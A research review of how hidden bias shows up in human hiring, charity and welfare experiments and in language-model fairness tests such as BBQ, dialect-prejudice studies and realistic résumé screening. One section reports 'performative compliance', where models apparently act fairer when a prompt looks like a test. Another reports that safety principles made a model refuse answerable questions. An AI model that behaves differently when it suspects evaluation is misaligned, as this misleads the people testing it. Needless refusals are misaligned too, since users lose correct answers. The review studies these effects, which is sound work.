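People may also feel objective because they believe they know more than they do. In a 1994 experiment by Yzerbyt and colleagues, which Kang and colleagues describe, participants answered 20 questions about the personality of someone they knew to be an archivist or a comedian. The researchers led some participants to believe, falsely, that they had heard information about this particular person. Those participants answered "I don't know" about 5 times on average, compared with 10 for the others, and gave more answers that matched the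 stereotype. Afterwards they said they had described a real person, not a stereotype.

Cunningham and de Quidt group the 2004 study by Norton and colleagues with research on signalling, in which people care about what their choices reveal to others or to themselves. Either concern could lead someone to fit their reasons to a choice, and the decisions might look the same in both cases.

### Committing to criteria in advance

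If people discriminate by adjusting the criteria to suit a candidate, fixing the criteria beforehand should stop them. Uhlmann and Cohen tested this in their third experiment, with 117 participants. Those who committed to criteria for the police chief job before learning the applicant's sex did not discriminate. Those who made no such commitment discriminated in favour of the man.

Unbiased participants would show no gap between the male and female applicants in either group. If people disliked the idea of a female police chief and acted on that directly, the gap would appear in both groups, because committing to criteria should make little difference. A gap only among those who hadn't committed suggests that bias affects decisions by changing the criteria people use. This is stronger evidence than the shifts in stated importance, because the researchers changed how people set the criteria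 and saw the decisions change.

However, each combination of commitment and applicant's sex had fewer than 30 people on average. With groups of that size, a real gap of half a standard deviation between the male and female applicants would reach statistical significance only about half the time, so the experiment can't rule out that some discrimination remained. Committing to criteria might also have made people think harder, or feel that someone would check their work. A comparison group that committed to something irrelevant would have helped to rule out these explanations.

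Even when their criteria are firm, people can interpret the same behavior differently depending on who does it. Gawronski and colleagues give the example of a manager who has decided to promote whoever is most assertive. Mark and Maria both get angry with someone who missed a deadline, and the manager sees Mark as assertive and Maria as volatile. Mark gets the promotion without the manager changing how much assertiveness counts.

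Two experiments that Kang and colleagues describe show how this can happen. In 1983, Darley and Gross showed people a 12-minute video of a girl called Hannah answering questions, with deliberately mixed results. Viewers who believed she was rich took the video as confirmation that she was smart, while those who believed she was poor took it as confirmation that she was not so bright. People who learned about her family's finances but didn't see the video declined to judge her intelligence on that basis. The video gave viewers a respectable basis for a judgement, although it didn't support one conclusion over the other.

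In the other experiment, published in 2001, Rudman and Glick compared a competent, self-promoting woman with an equally self-promoting man. When the job description called for cooperation, participants rated the woman less hirable than the man, at 2.84 against 3.52 on a five-point scale. They rated her lower on social skills but not on competence. When the job did not require cooperation, they showed no bias. An employer who had committed in advance to hiring someone cooperative could still have shown the same bias.

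### Would the results hold today?

Most of these experiments are about 20 years old, and preferences have changed. Dolan (2024), in *Anti-women bias in job application outcomes has declined over time*, reports on a study of 44 years of job applications in which discrimination against women in traditionally male jobs fell significantly, while bias against men in traditionally female jobs persisted. The construction and police chief results may therefore overstate the bias women now face when applying for such jobs.

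*Creative destruction in science*, a later paper by Tierney, Hardy, Uhlmann and colleagues, argues that a replication should not only repeat the original procedure but also add measures, conditions and groups of participants that can test competing theories. The paper applies this approach to gender discrimination in hiring. The change in preferences makes an exact repeat of the police chief experiment hard to interpret. If today's participants had no preference for a male police chief, they would have no reason to adjust the criteria in his favour, and the experiment would find no effect even if people still adjust criteria when they do have a preference. A better replication would first find a job and a group for which participants still show a clear preference, then swap the credentials and recruit enough people to measure the shift on each criterion separately.

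## Can choices alone reveal a hidden preference?

Choices can reveal a hidden preference when they contradict one another in a particular way. Cunningham and de Quidt show how to recognise these contradictions without asking people for their reasons or timing their reactions. The method depends on an assumption about when a hidden preference has the most influence, and experiments give that assumption mixed support.

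Their main example is a manager who chooses between pairs of job applicants. Each applicant is a man or a woman and has either an MBA or a PhD. When the two degrees match, the manager picks the woman. When the degrees differ, the manager picks the man, whichever degree he has. This gives four choices:

- the woman with an MBA over the man with an MBA
- the man with an MBA over the woman with a PhD
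- the woman with a PhD over the man with a PhD
- the man with a PhD over the woman with an MBA

The last choice leads back to the first applicant, so no ranking of the four applicants from best to worst could produce these choices. The woman with an MBA would have to rank above herself. If the applicants are placed at the corners of a square, the arrows between them trace a figure 8, which gives the pattern its name.

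A manager who simply preferred men would always pick the man, and one who cared only about degrees would always pick the same degree, so neither would produce a cycle. This manager favours women when sex is the only difference and men when the degrees could also explain the choice. The difference in degrees provides a cover reason whichever degree the man has.

### Two layers of preference

Cunningham and de Quidt describe such a person with a utility function, a formula that gives each option a total score. The chooser picks the option with the higher total:

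u(x, z) = v(x) + Σ xᵢ kᵢ tᵢ(x, z)

Here *x* is the applicant being assessed and *z* is the other applicant. Each attribute *xᵢ* is +1 or −1, for example +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. The *explicit value* v(x) depends only on *x*. The rest of the formula adds up the implicit preferences over all the attributes. For each attribute, *kᵢ* is the direction of the implicit preference (+1, −1, or 0 if there is none), and *tᵢ*(x, z) is its influence in this particular comparison.

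Suppose the explicit value is +1 for women and −1 for men, and degrees add nothing. The manager also has an implicit preference for men (*k* = +1), with an influence of 0.5 when only sex differs and 2 when the degree differs too.

| Comparison | Woman's total | Man's total | Manager picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same degree | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | Woman |
| Different degrees | −1 (1 − 2) | 1 (−1 + 2) | Man |

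Each row covers two of the four choices, so together the rows produce the full cycle. If the influence were constant, the manager would always pick the woman (if it were below 1) or always pick the man (if above 1).

Explicit values of 0.5 and −0.5 with influences of 0 and 1.5 would give the same totals. The choices therefore show only that the pull towards men is stronger when the degrees differ, not how much the manager "really" likes men or women.

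Choices can also fail to reveal a hidden preference. Suppose the manager in the example cares a lot about degrees, so that a PhD adds 1.5 to an applicant's total and an MBA subtracts 1.5. The man with an MBA now scores −0.5 and the woman with a PhD scores 0.5. The manager picks the PhD whenever the degrees differ and the woman whenever they match, which fits a simple ranking. The implicit preference is as strong as before, but the choices no longer reveal it, so a test that finds no cycle does not rule out bias. Cunningham and de Quidt therefore recommend comparisons in which people are likely to be nearly indifferent.

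### What the cycle proves, and what it assumes

The main assumption, *dilution*, is that an implicit preference about an attribute has at least as much influence when the options also differ in additional ways. Suppose a woman with a Harvard PhD competes against a series of men. The influence of an implicit preference about sex can't fall as the man's degree changes from a Harvard PhD to a Harvard MBA to a Yale MBA, because each change adds a difference. Dilution doesn't determine whether the influence is greater against a man with a Harvard MBA or one with a Yale PhD, because neither set of differences includes the other. A second assumption, *equivalence*, is that influence depends only on which attributes differ, not on who has which.

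Which preference counts as hidden depends on dilution, the assumption that a hidden preference has more influence when the candidates differ in more ways. If its influence instead fell as differences were added, the same four choices would indicate an implicit preference for women, which affected the manager's choice only in direct comparisons. The cycle itself shows only that the manager's preference changes with the comparison. Calling the preference for men "implicit" also requires assuming that hidden preferences show up in mixed comparisons. Researchers can test part of this assumption by adding a third difference, such as the university. A manager who picked men when only sex and degree differed should then favour them at least as strongly, provided the universities are about equally good.

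The main theorem extends the reasoning to any collection of choices. A researcher starts with a guess about someone's implicit preferences, such as "favours men, neutral about degrees". The guess can explain the choices unless they contain one or more cycles that go the wrong way for every implicit preference in the guess. A cycle goes the wrong way for a supposed preference for men if men lose where sex has more influence and win where it has less, or if the influence is equal.

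In the figure 8, men lose when only sex differs and win when the degree differs too. This pattern fits a hidden preference for men, but not a hidden preference for women or the absence of any hidden preference. A hidden preference about degrees can't explain the cycle either, because the MBA and the PhD each win once when the degrees differ, and these results cancel out.

Shorter cycles are less informative. Suppose the manager picks a woman with an MBA over a woman with a PhD, the woman with a PhD over a man with a PhD, and the man with a PhD over the woman with an MBA. This cycle could reveal a hidden preference for men, for PhDs or for both.

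Some cycles would contradict the theory. For example, a manager might pick the woman when both applicants have MBAs, the MBA when both are men, the man when both have PhDs, and the PhD when both are women. Only one attribute differs in each comparison, so sex has the same influence when the woman wins as when the man wins. Under the two assumptions, no set of implicit preferences could explain these choices.

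Interactions between attributes, such as employers valuing an MBA more in a man, can't explain the figure 8. v(x) already allows for them because it can give each of the four applicants any value, and fixed values produce a ranking, never a cycle. Interactions are a bigger problem when researchers only compare averages, as in Snyder's film experiment. However, the formula doesn't allow for implicit preferences for combinations of attributes, such as a hidden preference for white men but not for other men.

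Alternatively, a manager who prefers women might infer from the pair that whichever degree the man has is the better one. Cunningham and de Quidt find this implausible, since being male would have to be a bad sign about the applicant but a good sign about the degree. They also consider whether mixed comparisons are harder. People may pay less attention to each attribute when there is more to compare, but that would usually weaken a preference for women, not turn it into a preference for men.

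### Rules, reputation and gut feelings

At least three kinds of manager could make these four choices, and only some of them have anything to hide.

A manager might prefer men but follow a rule that an equally qualified woman gets the job. When the qualifications differ, the rule doesn't apply and the manager is free to pick the man. The rule could come from the employer or from the manager's own conscience.

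A manager might also prefer men but want to hide it. Cunningham and de Quidt model an observer who doesn't know the manager's preferences and updates a guess after each choice. Suppose the observer is equally uncertain about the manager's preferences about a candidate's sex and degree. If the manager picks a man over a woman with the same degree, the observer's estimate of how strongly the manager prefers men rises by 0.80 standard deviations. If the degrees differ, it rises by only 0.56, because the observer attributes part of the choice to the degree.

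That difference can reverse a decision. Suppose the manager privately values a man at 1 and a woman at −1, and loses 1.5 for every standard deviation by which the observer's estimate rises (and gains as much when it falls). With equal degrees, the man is worth 1 − 1.20 = −0.20 and the woman 0.20, so the manager chooses the woman. With different degrees, the man is worth 1 − 0.85 = 0.15 and the woman −0.15, so the manager chooses the man. These calculations make the strong assumptions that the observer expects the manager to be indifferent and doesn't suspect them of managing their reputation. The observer can even be the manager, who may want to keep believing they are fair.

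The manager may instead have a gut feeling in favour of men and sincerely want to ignore it. If two applicants differ only in sex, any difference in how the manager feels about them must come from that, and the manager can discount it completely. If their degrees differ too, the feeling might be a sound reaction to the degrees. When the manager is equally unsure about both sources, half of the gut feeling in favour of men still affects the decision.

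This explanation doesn't always satisfy dilution. If the applicants also differ in race, and the manager wants to discount feelings about race as well, only a third of the feeling about sex affects the choice, down from half. Cunningham and de Quidt show that dilution holds for gut feelings in special cases, such as when there are only two attributes.

A manager who is following a rule, one who is protecting a reputation and one who is making an honest mistake can all make the same four choices, so telling them apart takes other evidence. In an earlier version of the theory, Cunningham and de Quidt suggest looking at whether past choices constrain later ones. They should constrain a manager who is signalling to someone who remembers those choices, but not one who is trying to work out their own preferences. In this theory, "implicit" therefore means only that a preference about an attribute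 has more influence when the options also differ in other ways, whether or not the manager is aware of it.

### Risk as an excuse for keeping the money

Exley (2016) tested whether people use risk as an excuse not to give to charity. Participants chose between a certain payment and a lottery. In some choices, both options paid the same recipient, either the participant or charity, so the choice depended only on attitudes to risk. In others, one option paid the participant and the other paid charity, so participants could use risk as a reason to keep the money.

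To make the amounts comparable, Exley first found how much money for charity each participant considered slightly better than $10 for themselves. The lotteries had seven chances of winning, from 5% to 95%. Compared with choices that involved no conflict, participants accepted more risk when the lottery would pay them and less when it would pay charity. A consistent dislike of risk would have reduced the appeal of both lotteries equally.

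Cunningham and de Quidt reanalysed the choices of 86 participants, looking for cycles in each person's answers. Each participant had seven opportunities to produce a cycle, making 602 opportunities in total. About 18% of these contained a cycle that indicated implicit selfishness, and 44 people (51%) produced at least one. One choice in each selfish cycle was not part of the experiment, so Cunningham and de Quidt inferred it from participants' answers about $10, assuming that people would make the same trade-off with smaller amounts.

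The 51% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who choose at random also produce cycles. Cunningham and de Quidt calculate that random choices would produce one of the three kinds of cycle they looked for 25% of the time, compared with 33% in the data. If random cycles were split evenly among the three kinds, about 46% of people choosing at random would produce at least one selfish cycle in seven tries, but only about 11% would produce two or more. Repeated selfish cycles are much better evidence of a real tendency, because 33 of the 86 participants (38%) produced two or more.

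The other two kinds of cycle concerned risk itself. Cycles indicating a hidden preference for safety appeared 10% of the time, and cycles in the opposite direction appeared 5% of the time. Random choices should have produced both equally often, so this difference also suggests something more than noise. The same comparison wasn't possible for selfishness, because the experiment lacked the choices needed to detect hidden generosity.

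Another task gives a partial check on whether the selfish cycles reflect excuses. Participants could avoid finding out whether a choice that benefited them would hurt someone else. Those with a selfish cycle were about 17 percentage points more likely to avoid finding out, although the difference was significant only at the 10% level. People who showed a hidden preference for safety were also more likely to do this, perhaps because the task involved uncertainty too.

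### When each person decides only once

Participants in Exley's experiment made many similar choices, and people who remember their earlier answers may try to be consistent. Researchers can spread the choices out or put unrelated questions between them. They can also give each person only one choice, but then a cycle in the group's choices may not reflect a cycle in anyone's preferences.

A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most three of the four choices in a figure 8. A group of consistent people can therefore average at most 75% agreement, so only a higher average proves that someone is inconsistent. The average in the wheelchair and film experiment by Snyder and colleagues was about 71%, which is too low to prove this. For cycles of three choices, the threshold is two-thirds.

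Ratings and awards avoid this problem because they can show whether people treat an applicant differently depending on who else is being considered. Cunningham and de Quidt give the example of a judge who gives a Black and a white defendant equal sentences when sentencing them together, but gives long sentences to two Black defendants and short sentences to two white defendants. The judge favors white defendants only when no Black defendant is sentenced alongside them, so no direct comparison can expose the bias.

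DeSante (2013) collected similar data on welfare payments. A representative sample of Americans saw two application forms side by side and could divide up to $1,500 between the applicants. Anything left over would go towards the government deficit. The names suggested that the applicants were Black (Latoya and Keisha) or white (Laurie and Emily). Some participants also saw an assessment of each applicant's work ethic.

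Cunningham and de Quidt reanalysed the awards of 753 participants. Among those who saw no assessment of work ethic, their estimates imply the following averages:

| Pair of applicants | Award to a Black applicant | Award to a white applicant |
|---|---|---|
| One Black, one white | $595 | $551 |
| Both of the same race | $559 | $586 |

Black applicants received $44 more than white applicants in mixed pairs, but $27 less in same-race pairs. The gap therefore moved by $71 in favour of white applicants when participants could not compare the two directly (*p* = 0.02, meaning chance alone would produce a shift at least this large about 2% of the time). When participants did see an assessment of work ethic, the gap moved by $66 (*p* = 0.08).

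Participants spent slightly more in total when more of the applicants were white: about $1,118 on two Black applicants, $1,145 on a mixed pair and $1,172 on two white applicants. But in mixed pairs, they gave more of the money to the Black applicant. This pattern fits a hidden preference well, because an unequal split between a Black and a white applicant is conspicuous, while a total of $1,118 could have many explanations.

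But the evidence is weaker than the $71 figure suggests. Five of the six differences across conditions went in the predicted direction, but only one was significant by itself. A joint test of all six gave *p* = 0.08, although their average of $34 was highly significant. Interpreting these results also requires an assumption beyond dilution, because race changes from something the applicants share to something that distinguishes them. Cunningham and de Quidt assume that hidden racial preferences have more influence when the applicants are of the same race, which they consider intuitive because many other things could explain why someone awards little to both applicants.

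### Hiring people for a logic test

In *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination*, Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues (2024) used a hiring experiment in Berlin to look for hidden preferences for men or women. Eighty people took a general knowledge quiz, a word-search test and a logic test. Then 240 other people acted as employers and chose from pairs of these candidates. They earned €6 if the person they hired had beaten the other candidate on the logic test.

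Employers saw each candidate's sex and any certificate for scoring in the top 30% on the knowledge or word test. After each choice, they could show that they didn't care who won by letting chance decide in exchange for 10 cents. Employers never worked with the candidates, and their decisions had no effect on them, so a dislike of working with women couldn't explain any bias. A belief that men are better at logic could, although the women had done about as well as the men.

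Each employer made nine choices. The first was always between a man and a woman with different certificates. For about half of the employers, the woman had the word certificate and the man had the knowledge certificate, and for the others it was the other way round. Two of the later choices were between a man and a woman with the same certificate.

Employers hired the man 58.0% of the time when the certificates differed, a 16.0-percentage-point advantage over the woman, and 56.8% of the time when they matched, a 13.5-point advantage. The difference between these advantages could easily be chance (*p* = 0.77). Someone who compared only the averages would conclude that the cover reason made no difference.

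But averages can conceal people who switch in opposite directions. Barron and colleagues point out that these averages could arise if no employer discriminated implicitly or if 77% did, so they looked at individual employers. About 13% (31 people) picked the woman in both pairs with matching certificates and turned down the 10 cents at least once. Yet about 65% of these 31 had hired the man when the certificates differed.

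Each certificate went to the man in about half the cases, so if these employers had favoured women in every comparison, they should have hired the man at most half the time on average. They hired him more often than that, and Barron and colleagues estimate from the excess that 4–8% of all employers discriminated implicitly against women. The researchers describe the excess as significant, but the test gave *p* = 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Some employers may also have been following a rule, because many German organisations have a policy of hiring the woman when two candidates are equally qualified.

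About 30% of employers gave up both of their choices between equally qualified candidates, refusing to use sex as a criterion. When the candidates' certificates differed, these employers hired the man 46% of the time, so they showed no sign of a hidden preference for men.

A different test looked for cycles of three choices. Some employers first chose a man with one certificate over a woman with the other, but later favoured the woman's certificate when choosing between two candidates of the same sex. Barron and colleagues classified these employers as implicit discriminators if they also showed no preference for men between equally qualified candidates. This group made up 9.6% of all employers. Employers' opinions about which certificate was more useful also shifted partly to fit their choices, much like the changing criteria in the police chief experiment.

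Even a perfectly rational employer could choose in a cycle here, because the payment depended on whether the chosen candidate beat one particular rival. For example, three candidates' scores might vary from day to day, with the first equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first would then beat the second five times out of nine, and the second would beat the third, and the third the first, just as often. Barron and colleagues found that the candidates' real scores would not produce such a cycle, but employers had to choose without knowing those scores.

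Noise is a more serious problem. Suppose every employer had a 57% chance of hiring the man in any comparison. About 18% would pick the woman twice when the certificates matched, and 57% of that group would hire the man when they differed. The actual figures were 13% and 65%, which are fairly close given that the second is based on 31 people. About 20 employers favoured women when the certificates matched but hired the man when they differed, and about 22 did the reverse.

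Barron and colleagues checked for noise by looking for hidden discrimination against men and against each of the two certificates, and found none. The knowledge certificate is the most useful comparison because employers favored the word certificate about as strongly as they favored men, choosing the candidate who had it about 57% of the time when the certificates differed. Noise alone could therefore have produced a similar apparent bias against the knowledge certificate. Finding no such bias is some evidence against the noise explanation, but a test this small could easily miss it.

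A stronger test would have each employer make all four choices in the figure 8. If an employer picks the man with a constant probability *p*, the cycle that suggests a hidden preference for men and the opposite cycle each have a probability of *p*²(1 − *p*)². With *p* = 0.5, that is a 1 in 16 chance for each. Noise of this kind therefore can't make one cycle more likely than the other, even if employers generally lean towards men. Barron and colleagues gave each employer only one choice between a man and a woman with different certificates, because repeating it with the sexes reversed might have revealed what the experiment was about. A tester can avoid this problem with a language model by presenting each choice in a new conversation.

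## Are models more biased when the case is ambiguous or the group only implied?

Some models are more biased in these cases, but most of the experiments showing this differ from the ones on people. Dovidio and Gaertner's hiring experiment varied whether the candidate's qualifications gave students a respectable reason to say no, and the students always knew the candidate's race. Tests of language models more often vary how visible the group is. If a model treats people worse when it has to infer their race, this may be because its fairness training doesn't cover such cases, not because an excuse is available.

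Researchers often conflate three different changes to a test. Suppose a model screens job applications. A tester could make the evidence ambiguous by giving an applicant strong references but little experience. The tester could also imply the applicant's race through a name or dialect instead of stating it, or add realistic details about the company and the competition for the job to a bare question. Mixed evidence gives the model a plausible neutral reason to reject the applicant, which could hide bias. Implying the applicant's race doesn't provide a neutral reason, but it makes a biased decision harder to notice. Realistic details may provide a neutral reason by accident, for instance if the company says it interviews very few people.

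### Questions without enough information

BBQ, a set of test questions that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, includes versions of its questions with and without enough information to answer them. A question of this kind might describe a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old in a phone shop and ask which of them was struggling with a new phone. The ambiguous version gives no other information, so the right answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds who was struggling, sometimes the older person and sometimes the younger.

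*MASCRDM* (2026) sets out how BBQ measures bias on the disambiguated questions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the score is:

bias = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ all answers except "unknown") − 1

For ambiguous questions, researchers multiply the bias score by the proportion of wrong answers. The result equals the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of opposite ones, divided by the total number of ambiguous questions, so a model that always answers "unknown" scores 0.

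*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) gives scores for a base model on 2,052 questions of each type, with and without a list of safety principles in the prompt:

| Prompt | Ambiguous: correct | Ambiguous: bias | Disambiguated: correct | Disambiguated: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No principles | 25.7% | 0.250 | 86.9% | 0.077 |
| Safety principles | 92.4% | 0.040 | 48.8% | 0.118 |

Without the principles, bias was about three times as high on the ambiguous questions as on the disambiguated ones. This looks like the human pattern, but the model may have relied on stereotypes to the same degree in both cases and shown more bias on the ambiguous questions only because it made far more mistakes on them. It wrongly named a person in about 74% of the ambiguous questions, and by the usual scoring about two-thirds of those answers followed the stereotype. On the disambiguated questions, only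 13% of its answers were wrong. If all of those named the wrong person, and half of the questions had a stereotyped answer, then about 65% of the mistakes followed the stereotype, with a margin of error from 56% to 73%.

The safety principles in the prompt cut the ambiguous score to 0.040, mostly by making the model answer "unknown". The model now named a person in less than 8% of cases, but about three quarters of those answers followed the stereotype, so the stereotype seems to have survived. The model also answered fewer than half of the disambiguated questions correctly, because it often said "unknown" when the text contained the answer. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026), in *Silenced Biases*, warn more generally that question-and-answer tests can count refusals as fairness and miss the preferences behind them.

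BBQ accuracy is a poor substitute for the bias score. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that models' rankings by BBQ accuracy agree more with their rankings on reasoning tests than with their rankings on other bias tests. The wording of the neutral option also affects how models answer. In a pilot for *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a version for Bangladesh, models almost never chose a literal translation of "unknown", so the final test used "not enough information".

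The ambiguous BBQ questions also differ from an ambiguous job application, where a weak point is a reason to reject the candidate. Nothing in these questions is a reason to name either person, and the model can always decline to guess, so a biased answer has no plausible neutral justification. A model that gives a biased answer is like an employer who fills gaps in an application with beliefs about the candidate's group, which was one of the rival explanations for the hiring experiment.

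Description-based tests vary how explicitly a question states the stereotype. For example, a question might describe someone who sleeps through the alarm and misses a deadline, without using the word "lazy". Pan, Raj and colleagues (2025) tested six models this way in *What's Not Said Still Hurts*. The models had learned to avoid linking groups directly to loaded words, but they still reinforced the same stereotypes when a realistic description conveyed the idea. This fits the claim that models show less bias where it would be obvious. But describing laziness gives a model no new reason to attribute it to one group over another, so the test doesn't show that the bias depends on having a plausible justification.

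### Dialect in place of a label

The best-known evidence on implied groups comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English or Standard American English and asked what the writer was like. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". Neither text mentioned race. In the many pairs where both texts had the same meaning, any difference in a model's response had to come from the dialect.

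When the researchers asked GPT-4 explicitly about African Americans, the adjectives it associated with them most strongly were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For writers of African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in people since 1933. The models also assigned these writers less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, convicted them and sentenced them to death more often.

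Training on human feedback made the models' stated views more positive but did not improve their associations with dialect. This resembles aversive racism, but the two questions differ in more than whether they name the group, since one is about a whole group and the other is about the writer of a particular informal text. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against dialects, or against any departure from standard English, could explain the results, and concluded that neither was an adequate explanation.

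Newer models still show dialect bias, but naming the group no longer reliably reduces it. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated each tweet separately, two showed less bias if the prompt named the dialect, as Hofmann and colleagues would have predicted. When the models saw both tweets together, naming the dialect increased bias in two models. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found more bias when the prompt named dialect speakers than when it only quoted their dialect.

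The side-by-side result is especially hard to reconcile with the human pattern. Giving different ratings to two tweets with the same meaning makes the bias about as obvious as it can be. Direct comparison helped Black applicants in DeSante's welfare experiment, but it made the models more biased. DeepSeek-V3's standardised gap between the dialects grew by 52% on average when it rated the tweets together.

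The associations can also be weak. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) measured how likely ten open-weight models (whose internal numbers anyone can download) were to describe someone as a bad tenant, neighbour or roommate. African American English raised the probability of negative adjectives by about 17% on average, only modestly more than a meaningless difference did, such as whether the person liked red or blue. Both "dirty" and "clean" became more likely as descriptions of a roommate, which suggests that some of the effect comes from how models process unfamiliar text rather than from a coherent prejudice.

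### When "black" might be a colour

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked for a mechanism by comparing Meta's open model Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the post-training meant to make a model helpful and safe. In explicit prompts, they asked the model whether it agreed that, for example, black was related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In implicit prompts, they asked it to pair the words itself.

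Alignment cut biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1% on the explicit prompts but raised them from 64.1% to 91.4% on the implicit prompts, where random pairing would give 50%. When the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the aligned model gave biased answers only 38.5% of the time. When the prompt made clear that "black" and "white" were colours, it gave biased answers 93.6% of the time, almost the same as when the prompt left the meaning open.

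The researchers then took the smaller Llama 3 8B's internal representations of "black" and "white" from the pairing task and inserted them into a prompt asking whether a blank referred to race or colour. In the aligned model, this made "colour" the more likely answer, about as strongly as representations from prompts explicitly about colour did. Representations from prompts with names made "race" more likely. The unaligned model showed almost no preference. Sun and colleagues infer that the aligned model did not represent race as possibly relevant, so its learned safeguards weren't triggered.

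To test this, they strengthened the concept of race inside the 8B model. Replacing its internal numbers for the two words with numbers from the phrase "Race: black and white" cut implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training it on 431 examples in which the words referred to race cut the figure to 42.4%. The most successful version of this training also reduced biased answers on BBQ's race questions from 46.5% to 26.4%. This suggests that the training helps beyond word pairing, although some versions made the model fail to give a definite answer about 17% of the time.

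The original result may not show racial bias. If the aligned model read "black" as a colour, pairing it with "guilty" may reflect expressions like "black mark" and be weak evidence of how the model treats Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial. That is a reasonable way to judge harm to readers, but it doesn't establish that the model would treat a Black person worse, and the results with names suggest that this model wouldn't have done so on the same task.

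The 8B model is also an imperfect stand-in for the 70B one. Even after alignment, it gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so it lacked the contrast between explicit fairness and implicit bias that the researchers wanted to explain. The experiments do support the claim that a safeguard can depend on whether a model recognises a subject as sensitive. This differs from the case of a person making an excuse, who can know the candidate's race.

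### Hiding the group in a puzzle

Names and dialects convey more than race, so Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, hid the group in logic puzzles. They started with 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two options, one of which was better for a person in the story. A dilemma of this kind might ask whether to report a colleague for taking office supplies. The experiment had three conditions:

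- In the neutral condition, the model chose an option without any demographic information.
- In the direct condition, the prompt listed four people with labels such as "man, Asian". The model then chose an option on the assumption that one of them was the person in the story.
- In the puzzled condition, the model had to work out the same labels from clues such as "A and B have the same gender" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian".

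Shafiei and colleagues counted how often adding demographic information reversed a model's neutral decision in a way that helped or harmed the person. They tested 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and several small open models, but left one out of the main results because it rarely gave a usable answer. When models had to work out the groups from hard puzzles instead of reading labels, the rate of harmful reversals was 4.4 percentage points higher, while the rate of helpful ones was only 0.9 points higher. The models almost always identified the right groups, so misunderstanding wasn't the cause.

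The researchers call this *performative compliance*, meaning a model acts fairly when a prompt looks like a fairness test and less fairly when it doesn't. But they didn't measure whether the models recognised a test, and the increase in harmful decisions affected everyone. The table shows the rate of helpful reversals minus the rate of harmful ones, in percentage points, averaged over 13 models.

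| Group | Labels | Hard puzzles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | +0.5 | −2.7 | −3.2 |
| Women | +2.8 | −0.9 | −3.7 |
| Non-binary people | +3.1 | −0.5 | −3.6 |
| White people | +2.8 | −0.1 | −2.9 |
| Black people | +1.9 | −1.4 | −3.3 |
| Asian people | +3.9 | +0.3 | −3.6 |
| Hispanic people | −0.1 | −5.1 | −5.0 |
| Muslims | +2.2 | −0.9 | −3.1 |

The puzzles mostly made the models harsher towards everyone. Bias should appear as a difference between groups, and most of those differences barely changed. Women were 2.3 points better off than men with labels and 1.8 with puzzles. Black people were 0.9 points worse off than white people with labels and 1.3 with puzzles. The only clear change was for Hispanic people, who went from 2.9 to 5.0 points worse off than white people.

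Solving a puzzle may also change a model's decisions whatever the puzzle is about. To test this, Shafiei and colleagues gave six models equally hard puzzles about people's favourite numbers and letters, and used first names to indicate race and gender. In three small models, these puzzles shifted decisions 85–100% as much as the original ones, so puzzle-solving was probably the main cause.

In DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, it produced only 19% and 33%, which the researchers take as evidence that the missing labels caused the rest. But the version with names had no labels either. If removing labels were enough to make these two models harsher, they should have been harsher there too, unless a first name works almost as well as a label. In the main experiment, GPT-4o and two other models instead became kinder when the puzzle hid the group.

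Puzzles don't provide an excuse for harming anyone, since the dilemma and the options stay the same. At most, the experiment shows that some models' decisions depend on how a person's identity is revealed. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found a related pattern in two open models, which responded more cautiously when users stated an identity than when their dialect implied it.

### A realistic hiring task

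Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, came closer to the human experiments. They had models decide whether to interview candidates for IT jobs. They used real résumés and changed only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. In a simple version of the task, the warnings seemed to work, and racial gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

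The gaps appeared when the researchers added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interviews 6–9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumé when the prompt included details about Meta. In Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, including when the details were about General Motors or the software company Palantir.

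Part of the gap's growth from 2 to 11 points may come from the percentage scale. Mistral accepted about 87% of candidates in the simple task, which left little room for a gap, but only about 40% in the realistic one. If we centre the two groups on those averages, the 2-point gap is about 0.18 in log-odds. The same log-odds bias would have produced a gap of about 4 points in the realistic task, but the observed 11 points is about 0.46 in log-odds. So the bias probably did grow, though by less than the percentages suggest.

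It isn't clear why the warnings stopped working. One warned of legal consequences and explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups, yet the gaps favoured those groups. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was interacting with the warnings, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted that language. The warnings might have contributed to the gaps, since the main results average over all four warnings and include no realistic condition without a warning.

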